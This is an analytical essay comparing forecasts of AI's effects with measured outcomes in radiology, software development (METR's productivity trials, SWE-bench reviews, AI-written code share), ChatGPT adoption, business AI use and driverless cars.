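Besides reading scans, radiologists supervise examinations, advise other doctors, teach, and decide how a scan should be done. Mousa cites a study that followed radiologists at three hospitals and found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images.

Suppose AI halves the time needed to read a scan. The radiologist's total time per scan then falls by 0.36 × 0.5, or 18%. If the number of scans rises by 22%, the saving disappears, because 1.22 × 0.82 is about 1. The table shows the result under other assumptions.

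| Share of time spent reading | Cut in reading time | Fall in total time per scan | Rise in scans that cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 27% | 10% | 11% |
| 36% | 50% | 18% | 22% |
| 36% | 100% | 36% | 56% |
| 90% | 50% | 45% | 82% |

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) cites the 27% cut in reading time, which is an average from pooled studies. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that radiology caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, which is enough to offset a 20% cut in reading time per case but not a 27% cut.

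The 36% figure is the weakest number here because it comes from a small 2012 study of staff radiologists in hospitals. A reader of Mousa's article pointed out that many radiologists now work from home and do little besides read scans. For someone who reads 90% of the time, as Hinton's former student may have done, the number of scans would have to rise by 82% to use up the time saved.

The calculation also assumes that other duties grow in step with the number of scans. Some do, such as reporting results to other doctors, but teaching does not necessarily. If none of them grew, the number of scans would have to double to offset the work saved by halving reading time. The 22% is therefore closer to a lower limit than to a best guess.

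Demand for scans has grown this much before. In the early 2000s, hospitals replaced film with digital images. Within a year, Vancouver General Hospital's radiologists became 27% more productive on ordinary X-rays and 98% more productive on CT scans, according to a study that Mousa describes. Results came back in about half the time, and doctors ordered more scans. The number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, slightly more than the 56% rise that would offset the complete automation of reading. Scanning also improved in other ways in those years, so faster reading was not the only cause. Demand can't rise like this forever, since CT scans and X-rays expose patients to radiation and each false alarm leads to more tests.

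Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed an AI tool for blood clots in the lungs through 117,063 scans in one American hospital system. The tool moved scans with suspected clots to the front of the queue. Over the period, the number of scans rose by 16%, the time from order to diagnosis stayed at 3.6 hours, and patients were no more likely to die. Each radiologist went from reading 5.3 of these scans a month to 10.4. Since the total rose by only 16%, about 40% fewer radiologists must have been reading them in a typical month. The hospitals may have concentrated the work among fewer people, with or without AI's help, and the researchers have not yet estimated how much the tool contributed. Ten scans a month is a tiny part of a radiologist's work, so the change is weak evidence of how many radiologists the hospitals needed.

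### The dispute of 2026

Some hospital executives now think regulation is the remaining obstacle to replacing some radiologists with AI. Mitchell Katz, who runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, said at a panel on 25 March that hospitals "could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if they took on the regulatory challenge (Radiology Business, *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*). He proposed that AI read mammograms first and that radiologists check only the ones it flags. Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital with tight finances, said this would be "a game-changer". Semafor also covered the story in *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026).

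David Lubarsky, the head of the Westchester Medical Center network, supplied the main evidence. He said that when his hospitals' AI gives a negative result for a woman who is not at high risk, it is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. If 50 of every 10,000 women screened have breast cancer, a program that called every mammogram normal would be wrong 50 times in 10,000. An AI that made only 3 errors would have found about 47 of the 50 cancers, or 94%, which is very good. But a program could achieve that by flagging far too many healthy women, and Lubarsky did not say how many his hospitals' AI flags. The number of errors counted also depends on how long the hospitals waited for missed cancers to appear.

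Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, replied that using AI without a radiologist would immediately cause "patient harm and death". Rishi Seth argued more carefully, in *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, that AI can detect a finding but does not judge what it means for a particular patient, and that nobody has settled who is responsible when it is wrong. He also doubted that replacing radiologists would save much, since their salaries are less than 1% of hospitals' operating costs. Ricky Hu (2026), a radiology resident with ten years in AI research, expects physicians to remain pivotal for another 10 to 20 years. All of them have a stake in the answer. The executives want to cut costs, Suhail and Hu work in the profession, and Seth is an officer of a company that sells AI tools to radiologists.

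Under Katz's plan, the Danish tools' many false alarms matter less than their misses, because a false alarm only takes up some of a radiologist's time, while nobody rechecks an X-ray on which the AI has missed a disease. The tools detected 72% to 91% of airspace disease, so between 9 and 28 of every 100 patients with it would go home without a radiologist having seen their X-ray. On the evidence so far, the plan is more plausible for mammograms than for chest X-rays.

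The case for keeping a radiologist on every scan depends on people and software making different mistakes. In an example that the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz gave Knowable Magazine, AI finds 95% of the nodules in a set of lung scans and radiologists find 90%. Together they would miss only 0.5% if their misses were unrelated, but in practice both tend to miss the faint nodules.

In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, showing radiologists the AI's predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its opinion as independent of their own, although both came from the same image. The researchers concluded that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to AI alone. This supports the principle behind Katz's plan, though not his timing, and counts against Suhail's claim that any reading by AI alone would be a disaster.

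Katz would need more than a change in New York's rules, because Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurers for older and poorer Americans, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. A hospital that let AI clear normal mammograms by itself would lose that payment for each one.

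## Software development: coding scores, expected speed-ups and measured ones

Forecasters of radiology could be wrong about the scans, the hospitals or the insurers. Coding allows a simpler comparison because the same skill appears in benchmarks and in paid work, so the ability stays roughly fixed while the thing being forecast changes. The ability view implies that forecasts of both test scores and effects at work should run late, whereas the target view implies that forecasts of the effects should run early.

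Some forecasts of coding scores ran late and others ran early. Forecasts of AI companies' revenue, much of which comes from coding tools, ran late. Forecasts of how much AI would speed up programmers ran early, and METR tested them in an experiment.

### METR's trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers worked on open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. The projects were about ten years old, had strict standards and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

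Each developer listed real tasks from the project, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split up any that would take more than about two hours. The developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. Then a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI, which allowed it on 136 of the 246 tasks and ruled it out on the other 110. When AI was allowed, developers could choose any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Developers recorded their screens and reported the time they spent on each task, including time on changes that a reviewer requested.

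Developers described each task before the coin flip, so AI could not look useful just by producing more code or splitting one job into several.

Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to forecast the result. These experts received details of the study design, the projects and the developers' experience with AI, and most could earn up to $50 for an accurate forecast. The economists expected AI to cut working time by 39%, the machine-learning experts by 38%, and the developers by 24%. Instead, the tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval: 2% to 39% longer). After the trial, the developers still thought AI had saved them time, estimating a 20% reduction.

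All three groups predicted the wrong direction of change, so the share of change foreseen is not a useful measure here. In percentage points of working time, the developers were wrong by 43, the machine-learning experts by 57 and the economists by 58. The two expert groups differed by only one point, which is further evidence that a forecaster's profession does not explain the errors.

The developers were generally reasonable judges of how long their work would take, but they misjudged the effect of AI. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they used AI.

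### Why AI slowed the developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five of them.

- The developers knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best.
- The projects were large and complicated, and developers reported that AI coped badly with them.
- AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code.
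- Much of what a programmer needs to know about an old project is unwritten, and AI did not use it.
- The developers were too optimistic, so they probably went on using AI on tasks where it cost them time.

Screen recordings of 74 tasks show that when developers used AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and instead spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. Reviewing and cleaning up AI's output took about 9% of their time and waiting took 4%.

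Inexperience with the tools does not seem to explain the slowdown. The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before slowed down by about as much as the rest, and Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Several hundred hours of practice might still have helped.

The setting is a more serious limit. The sixteen participants were an unusual group, experts working on old code they knew very well, and Becker and colleagues say that their results are consistent with large gains on new projects or unfamiliar code. Programmers who depended heavily on AI may also have declined to join, because they would have had to do about half their tasks without it. Some participants said that working with AI was slower but took less effort, and many kept using Cursor.

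None of these objections explains why the forecasts were wrong. The experts knew that the developers were experienced and the projects were large, and they still expected AI to cut completion time by more than a third.

### The follow-up

The result applies to tools that newer ones soon replaced. In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the findings in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and warned that the results were an unreliable guide to AI's current effect.

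| | Change in working time with AI | 95% interval | Equivalent speed (1 = without AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast for the first trial | −39% | | 1.64 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | | 1.32 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | | 1.25 |
| Measured, first trial | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Measured, second experiment, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
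| Measured, second experiment, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both intervals from the second experiment include zero, so neither result alone is enough to conclude that AI saved time. The central estimate for returning developers is a time saving about three quarters as large as the one the original group had forecast for the first trial.

METR thinks the true savings were larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks because the coin flip might have forced them to do those tasks without AI.

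Suppose a developer has ten tasks, each of which takes two hours without AI. On six of them AI saves nothing, and on the other four it cuts the time to half an hour. AI would save her 6 of 20 hours, or 30%. If she leaves two of those four tasks out of the experiment, it covers eight tasks and measures a saving of 3 hours in 16, or 19%. If she leaves out all four, the experiment measures no saving, although AI is as useful to her as before.

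This argument assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up, and the first trial gives some reason to doubt that. Still, one participant told METR that they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand, and a tenfold difference is hard to perceive by mistake. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have driven away developers for reasons unrelated to AI.

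Two other problems make the estimate less reliable. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was busy, so they could not say how long a task had taken. Some also never finished the tasks they had to do without AI, and one developer finished none of them.

### Experiments at companies

Before METR's trial, most experiments had found that AI helped programmers, and the experts may have based their forecasts on them. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, made programmers 56% faster, and a randomized trial inside a company that found a gain of 21%. The experts' forecasts fall between these two figures. But both experiments gave programmers artificial tasks. In the Copilot one, they wrote a very simple web server, a standard exercise that probably appears many times in AI models' training data.

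Other researchers have studied programmers' ordinary work, either in randomized field experiments or by comparing groups with and without access to AI tools. They found that AI raised output by 14% to 51%, measured in lines of code, saved changes or pull requests (proposals to add a change to a shared project). These counts can rise without programmers getting more done, because a programmer using AI can write longer code that does the same thing or split one change into three proposals.

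In METR's first trial, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour of work when they could use AI, but they took 19% longer, so they wrote roughly 24% more lines per hour actually worked (1.47 ÷ 1.19). Counting lines would therefore have shown a gain in the middle of the usual range, even though METR measured a slowdown for the same developers and tasks.

The company results could still be accurate for the programmers they studied. Earlier research mostly found that AI helps less experienced workers more, and few company programmers know their code as well as METR's participants did. The forecast of a 39% time saving was far too high for experts on old projects, but it may have been closer for new employees.

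### Code that passes the tests

Benchmark scores were another reason for forecasters to expect a speed-up. In early 2025 the best models could complete 40–52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified on their own. The tasks are real problems from open-source projects, and a program marks each solution by running tests on it.

Passing the tests is easier than satisfying a project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 changes written by AI, nearly all of which had passed the tests, and 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers were not told who had written each change.

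The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so even good code often fails a review. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, which turns a rate of 34% into a score of 50%. The models' adjusted scores were on average 24 points lower than their benchmark scores, and METR concluded that maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes were badly written, while others broke another part of the program or did not fix the problem.

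Someone who forecast the SWE-bench score exactly and took it as the share of real repairs that AI could handle would therefore have predicted AI's usefulness too early, as the target view implies. But a better model would write cleaner code and break less, which means that much of the gap between test scores and real use is due to models' lack of ability.

METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems with the models' changes, and it did not conclude that the models could never pass a review. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer can revise a change after a maintainer objects. The newest model in the comparison dates from September 2025. Acceptance rates rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores. Among only the models that were the best when they appeared, the difference was 4 points a year and could easily be chance.

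Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers wrote many of them to check one particular change, so the tests can reject a different solution that works. This seems to be rare in SWE-bench Verified. METR's maintainers reviewed AI changes that had failed the tests on 27 tasks, and found a valid change for only one task.

### Amodei's forecast of AI's share of code

In the best-known forecast about programming, Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months, and might be writing "essentially all of the code" within twelve, according to ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development*. The first deadline fell between June and September 2025 and the second in March 2026. He did not say whose code he meant, but *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) reported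 the forecast that week as one about software developers in general.

| Date | Whose code | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | The whole industry | ITPro judged the forecast nowhere near coming true |
| October 2025 | Anthropic | Redwood Research doubted that AI wrote 90% |
| January 2026 | Anthropic | The head of Claude Code put the share at "pretty much 100%" |
| February 2026 | Changes on the code-hosting site GitHub | Claude Code alone wrote about 4% |
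| 2026 | Google | Its parent company, Alphabet, put the share of new code at 50% |

The forecast was wrong for the industry as a whole at both deadlines. The 4% on GitHub is a low estimate of AI's share because it counts only one company's tool, but even Google, which builds its own leading models, had reached only half.

The forecast was closer to correct at Anthropic itself. In the autumn Amodei seemed to claim that it had already come true there, but Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that it probably had not. Three months later Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, wrote that he had not written any code himself for more than two months. According to Fortune (2026), he had submitted 22 changes on one day and 27 the day before. Cherny was promoting his own product, and his figure of "pretty much 100%" for Anthropic's code is not a measurement.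 If he was roughly right, Anthropic passed 90% within ten months of the forecast, which had said three to six, and had almost reached "essentially all" two months before the deadline for that.

People also disagree about what the forecast meant. The thread *Dario Amodei* begins with a yearly review that called it "False in the relevant sense". The reviewer argued that the number of lines is not a relevant measure, because anyone can write a short program that generates an enormous number of worthless lines. A reader replied that lines of code are a fairly natural reading of "the code".

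Forecasts of the share of code AI will write are poor guides to its ability or usefulness. If AI writes 90% of the lines and a programmer spends the day deciding what to ask for and checking the result, the programmer may be ten times as productive as without AI or, like METR's participants in early 2025, slower.

### How much faster programmers work in 2026

Because many programmers now refuse to work without AI, METR has tried other ways to measure its effect. Between February and April, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, students and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR asked the question.

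A speed-up on a task can overstate the value AI adds, because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. A researcher might use it to build an interactive display of her data in an hour instead of the days it would take by hand. But she would not have built the display without AI, and it may hardly matter to her project.

The respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a factor of 2.5 by March 2027. The 1.3 almost matches the speed-up of 1.32 that developers in the first trial had forecast, when the measured figure was 0.84. The survey asked different people, and about value rather than speed, but the match suggests that people remember what they believed at the time rather than what AI did for them. If so, the estimate for 2026 is probably too high as well.

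METR has other reasons to doubt these estimates. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who know about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and it was confident that both had exaggerated.

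Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, the researcher Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implied that coding agents had made individual researchers more than twice as productive, though others at METR disagree.

How much extra code speeds up research depends on how well it can substitute for other work, such as choosing experiments. If a researcher's output is the square root of the amount of code multiplied by the amount of other work, eight times as much code makes her √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. But if research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and coding used to take half her time, even instant coding could only double her output, because the other half would still take as long. She would also have no use for more than twice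 as much code, so an eightfold rise would mean either that the proportions are not fixed or that much of the new code is of little use. A reader of Kwa's argument described something in between, saying their team could test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

METR's newest method avoids the problem of refusal by letting everyone use AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same AI fine-tuning program run as fast as possible. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

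This is a large gain between two generations of one company's models. However, it was measured on a single task with an automatic measure of success, the kind of work that suits AI best. It also does not show how either group would have compared with people working alone.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

If AI makes researchers faster, AI companies should be improving their models faster too. METR staff looked for this at Anthropic, spending eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

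According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do.

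METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have moved 1.2 times as fast as before without that help, so AI multiplied the pace by about 1.7. Researchers told METR that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but showed signs that it might soon. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

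Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities.

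The assessment also has a weakness as evidence about real-world effects, because METR estimated AI's effect on research from the growth of benchmark scores. If benchmarks reward the kinds of task that AI is best at improving, the pace of progress on benchmarks could double with a smaller gain in what the models can do at work. METR calls the link between benchmark progress and ability at work uncertain.

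Anthropic's own formal estimate may have been too low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company's August report that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe from automated research, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Individual programmers have tended to overestimate how much AI helps them, but a company judging whether it has reached a threshold can err in the other direction.

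### Wrong, or a year or two early?

The experts' and developers' predictions for METR's first trial were wrong, not just early, because the tools already existed and the forecasters knew which tools, projects and people were involved. They misjudged the present, as the AI Futures Project did in *AI 2027*, and the developers made the same mistake again when they looked back on work they had just finished.

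Most of the steps that are blamed for early forecasts in the view examined here did not delay the developers in the trial, who had basic training and the tools, and were free to use them. They spent their time checking unreliable code and supplying knowledge that the model lacked. A better model could have removed much of that work, so the forecast error came mostly from overestimating the model's ability.

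The same predictions look a year or two early as forecasts about programming in general. In the second experiment, which began within months of the first, the central estimate for returning developers was an 18% time saving. The experts' forecast of 39%, which means working 1.64 times as fast, took longer to come true. If programmers worked 1.04 to 1.22 times as fast with AI in late 2025, and Fable 5 multiplies that speed by 1.8, they now work about 1.9 to 2.2 times as fast as they would without AI. The true figure could be well below 1.9, because the calculation multiplies results from very different tasks and the 1.8 comes from a task that suits AI. But the experts' forecast for the spring of 2025 has probably come true for many programmers by now.

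That would make the target view right about the direction of the error and the ability view wrong, since the ability view implies late forecasts most clearly for coding. The length of the delay fits the target view less well, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to take decades. They could reply that programming has few of the obstacles they describe, since programmers choose many of their own tools, tests catch many mistakes, and nobody needs a licence to write code. If so, the size of the error depends as much on the field as on whether someone forecasts a score or an effect.

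The other possibility is that the forecasts are still wrong, and that programmers in 2026 overrate AI as much as those of 2025 did. No experiment since the first trial has found a statistically significant speed-up over working without AI. If better experiments find that programmers who report working three times as fast are really working 1.2 times as fast, the target view would become much stronger, because models would have gone from solving half of SWE-bench to solving most of it while experts' working speed barely changed. METR's finding that Anthropic doubled its pace without a faster increase in computing power makes this less likely, since that should not have happened if the company's researchers gained almost nothing from AI. METR would like to survey the same people again, which would show whether their forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027 matches what they report then.

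Amodei's forecast supports this view more directly. In early 2026, Anthropic's staff said they had stopped writing code by hand, while Claude Code accounted for only 4% of changes on GitHub. Anthropic sells the same Claude Code that its staff use, so much of the gap probably came from obstacles like those Amodei described at large companies. The forecast was a few months early for Anthropic, but for the industry it is more than a year early and may still not have come true.

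## Forecasts of use: chatbots, business adoption and driverless cars

The software forecasts involved roughly the same ability but predicted different things. Forecasts of use allow the opposite comparison, because they all predict how widely people will use AI, but for very different kinds of AI. If the target view is right, all of these forecasts should run early. If the ability view is right, forecasts about chatbots, which work with text, should run late, while forecasts about driverless cars, which have to see and move, should run early, as Moravec's observation suggests. The ability view also implies that forecasts of business adoption should be mixed, since firms use AI for many kinds of work.

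### ChatGPT's users

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and expected little from it. In an internal chat poll, most staff guessed that it would get between 10,000 and 50,000 users, according to techyes' *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024). When someone suggested a million, colleagues called that wildly optimistic. Willison (2023) quotes another account, in which employees bet on the number of users in the first week and nobody guessed more than 100,000. ChatGPT had a million users within five days, at least ten times the highest bet.

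These forecasters already had the model, so they misjudged how many people would want to talk to it, not how quickly AI would improve. Their late forecast of an impact target counts against the target view. Only the direction of their error supports the ability view, because the usual explanation, that people underestimate how fast AI gains digital skills, doesn't apply.

The story is also famous because the number was so large. Many products attract few users, and hardly anyone writes about the staff who expected more.

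OpenAI's later expectations ran early. The Korean journalist 문 (2026) reports in *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* that the company had an internal target of a billion users by the end of 2025. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and 900 million in February 2026, and it reached a billion in July, seven months after the target date. From a base of 200 million weekly users in August 2024, the target implied 1.07 to 1.16 times as much growth by the end of 2025 as occurred, on a log scale. The error is small, and companies often set targets they don't expect to meet.

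Growth then sped up. Users had increased by 100 million in the five months between February and July, but ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026) reports a rise of 200 million in two months, to 1.2 billion weekly users by early November. A forecast that extended the spring's pace from July would have been about 1.06 billion.

A weekly count includes people who send a single message, so payment is a better sign that someone relies on the product. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* puts the number of paying ChatGPT users above 100 million in December 2026, or about one in twelve weekly users. In February it was roughly 60 million, or one in fifteen.

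### What firms expected and what they did

In its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the US Census Bureau asks firms whether they used AI in the last two weeks and whether they think they will be using it during the next six months. The expected shares form a series of forecasts, none selected with hindsight, that can be compared with the actual shares six months later. The Bureau sends the survey to about 200,000 firms every two weeks, from a sample of 1.2 million, so each firm receives it every twelve weeks. About 16% responded in the period covered by *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024).

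| When firms answered | Using AI | Expected within six months | Using AI about six months later | Share of change foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late February 2024 | 5.4% | 6.6% | 5.7% | About 3.5 |
| Start of 2025 | Under 9% | About 9% | About 9% | About 1 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% | 22% | 21.1% | 1.3 |
| Early May 2026 | 19.5% | At most 23% | 25.0% | At most 0.64 |

The figures for early 2025 come from Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026). Its growth rates also imply the 5.7% for September 2024. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) gives the expectation of 22%. The 23% is the highest expectation for December to May in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The later figures for actual use come from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which lists the result of each survey.

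The forecasts ran early in 2024, were about right in 2025 and ran late in 2026. The Census Bureau changed its question shortly before the outcome in the last row, but use had already reached 24.6% under the old wording a month before the six months ended.

The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, which covers a slightly earlier period, finds that adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then briefly faster, and recently about as expected. For the earliest forecasts, from the third quarter of 2023, TechInformed reports that firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but that it grew by only 14%. The size of that error is doubtful because Bonney and colleagues' figures rise from 3.7% in September 2023 to 5.4% in late February 2024, which is faster than the firms had expected.

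On average, firms' predictions of AI use came within 2 percentage points of actual use. A forecast of no change would also have come within 2 points on average from September 2023 to September 2025, because the share of firms using AI rose by only about 1.6 points every six months.

*AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels, describes the improvement as a learning curve. The late forecast of May 2026 suggests another explanation, that firms' expectations change more slowly than adoption does. Either way, firms' six-month plans for themselves should be easier to get right than a ten-year forecast about a whole profession. However, in late 2025 about one in ten respondents said they didn't know what their firm was doing.

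### Why the share using AI depends on the question

Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". A furniture maker that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could correctly answer no. The bureau then asked about use "in any of its business functions", and the share of businesses nationwide that reported using AI rose from 10% in September to 17.3% in November, according to Goldschlag. Allen found that the new wording raised reported use by 47% in professional services but by 159% in manufacturing, where more of the use was presumably in office work.

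Suppose someone saw the 10% in September 2025 and forecast 12% for the following March. The published figure was 18.9%, so the forecast looks very late, with a share of change foreseen of 0.22. But most of the apparent growth came from the change in the question, and the forecast may have been accurate on the measure the forecaster had in mind.

The Census Bureau changed the wording of its question again in October 2026 because of an executive order. It now asks firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Reported use went from 24.6% to 24.2% and then to 25.0%, so the new name seems to have made little difference.

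What a survey counts matters as much as the wording. Allen compares three good surveys for late 2025, which found that about 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI at work, and 78% of workers were employed by firms that used AI. All three can be right because about 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9% with at least 250 employ more than half of the workforce. A forecast that "40% of American business" would use AI by the end of 2025 would have been far too high, almost exact or far too low, depending on which survey was used to judge it.

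An even smaller share of workers, 12% in November 2025, had used generative AI every day in the previous week. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but that the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. The limited use and lack of reported effects are better evidence than the share of firms using AI for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that people adopt a technology long before they reorganise their work around it.

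### Promises and doubts about driverless cars

The roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated forecasts about self-driving cars on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every January since. He also keeps a list of 20 forecasts that major executives had made by 2017. Brooks reports in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) that 18 of them had come due by the end of 2025, some up to seven years earlier, and that none had come true.

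Brooks uses a strict definition of a self-driving car, writing that in 2017 the term meant one that an ordinary family could own and that needed no human help. He doesn't count today's robotaxis as driverless because they can call on people in a control room. Someone who does count them might judge the taxi forecasts less harshly, but nobody yet sells the family car that people had in mind. Brooks also chose which forecasts to list, and as a sceptic he had little reason to include cautious ones.

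More recent promises have also run early. In October 2025 Elon Musk said that Tesla's taxi service in Austin, which had started with about 30 cars, would have 500 by the end of the year. By November he was promising only to double the fleet. Reaching 500 cars would have taken about four doublings, and at most one seems to have happened. Tesla had also planned to start in six more cities by the end of the year, but it was operating in none of them.

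Brooks's own forecasts erred the other way. In 2018 he predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. He still thinks the service falls short of what people expected, because it uses remote helpers and its cars stop in fewer places than human drivers would.

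The form of Brooks's forecasts makes this kind of error more likely. He mostly predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year, so these forecasts can fail only if it happens sooner. The State of AI Report's predictions have the opposite bias, because they could hardly ever be late. Comparing Brooks's record with the executives' therefore exaggerates the difference between them.

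In January 2024 Brooks's doubts looked well founded. Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described sceptics as "ultimately validated" after the authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets. Cruise, Waymo's largest rival, had suspended its service, and General Motors closed it down that December. Two years later Brooks noted that Waymo operated in five American cities and had promised five more, and he thought it had a good chance of reaching ten during 2026. By September it operated in 14 cities, according to Compton (2026), *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, which includes new openings in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Herger (2026), *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counts 13 metropolitan areas. Waymo had therefore added eight or nine cities with four months of the year left, compared with the five Brooks had foreseen for the whole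 year.

Brooks also forecast that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. Waymo would have to more than triple its number of cities in about 16 months to prove him wrong.

The number of cities is a poor measure of how much people use the service. For California, regulators' data are better, and *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses them to report 1.53 million driverless rides in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. That was 50% more than a year earlier but only about 8% above the weekly peak in April, and rides fell by 3% over the whole summer quarter. The cars drove nearly half of their miles with nobody aboard. A forecast that extended the growth in cities or cars would have overestimated rides in 2026.

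The technical causes of the long delay are mostly rare situations that a human driver handles without much thought. Brooks describes a Waymo car that tried three times to squeeze past a delivery truck with a nine-foot load hanging off the back, and left only after what he took to be remote help. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars asked people to confirm what to do at so many dark traffic lights that the requests piled up and the cars blocked junctions. A better model would have solved both problems. Brooks wrote that remote help was believed to happen every few miles, but Hubbard's figures show 4.9 remote assistance stops per 1,000 miles, or about one every 200 miles. The two may not count the same thing, because a car can ask for advice without stopping.

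### Comparing the errors

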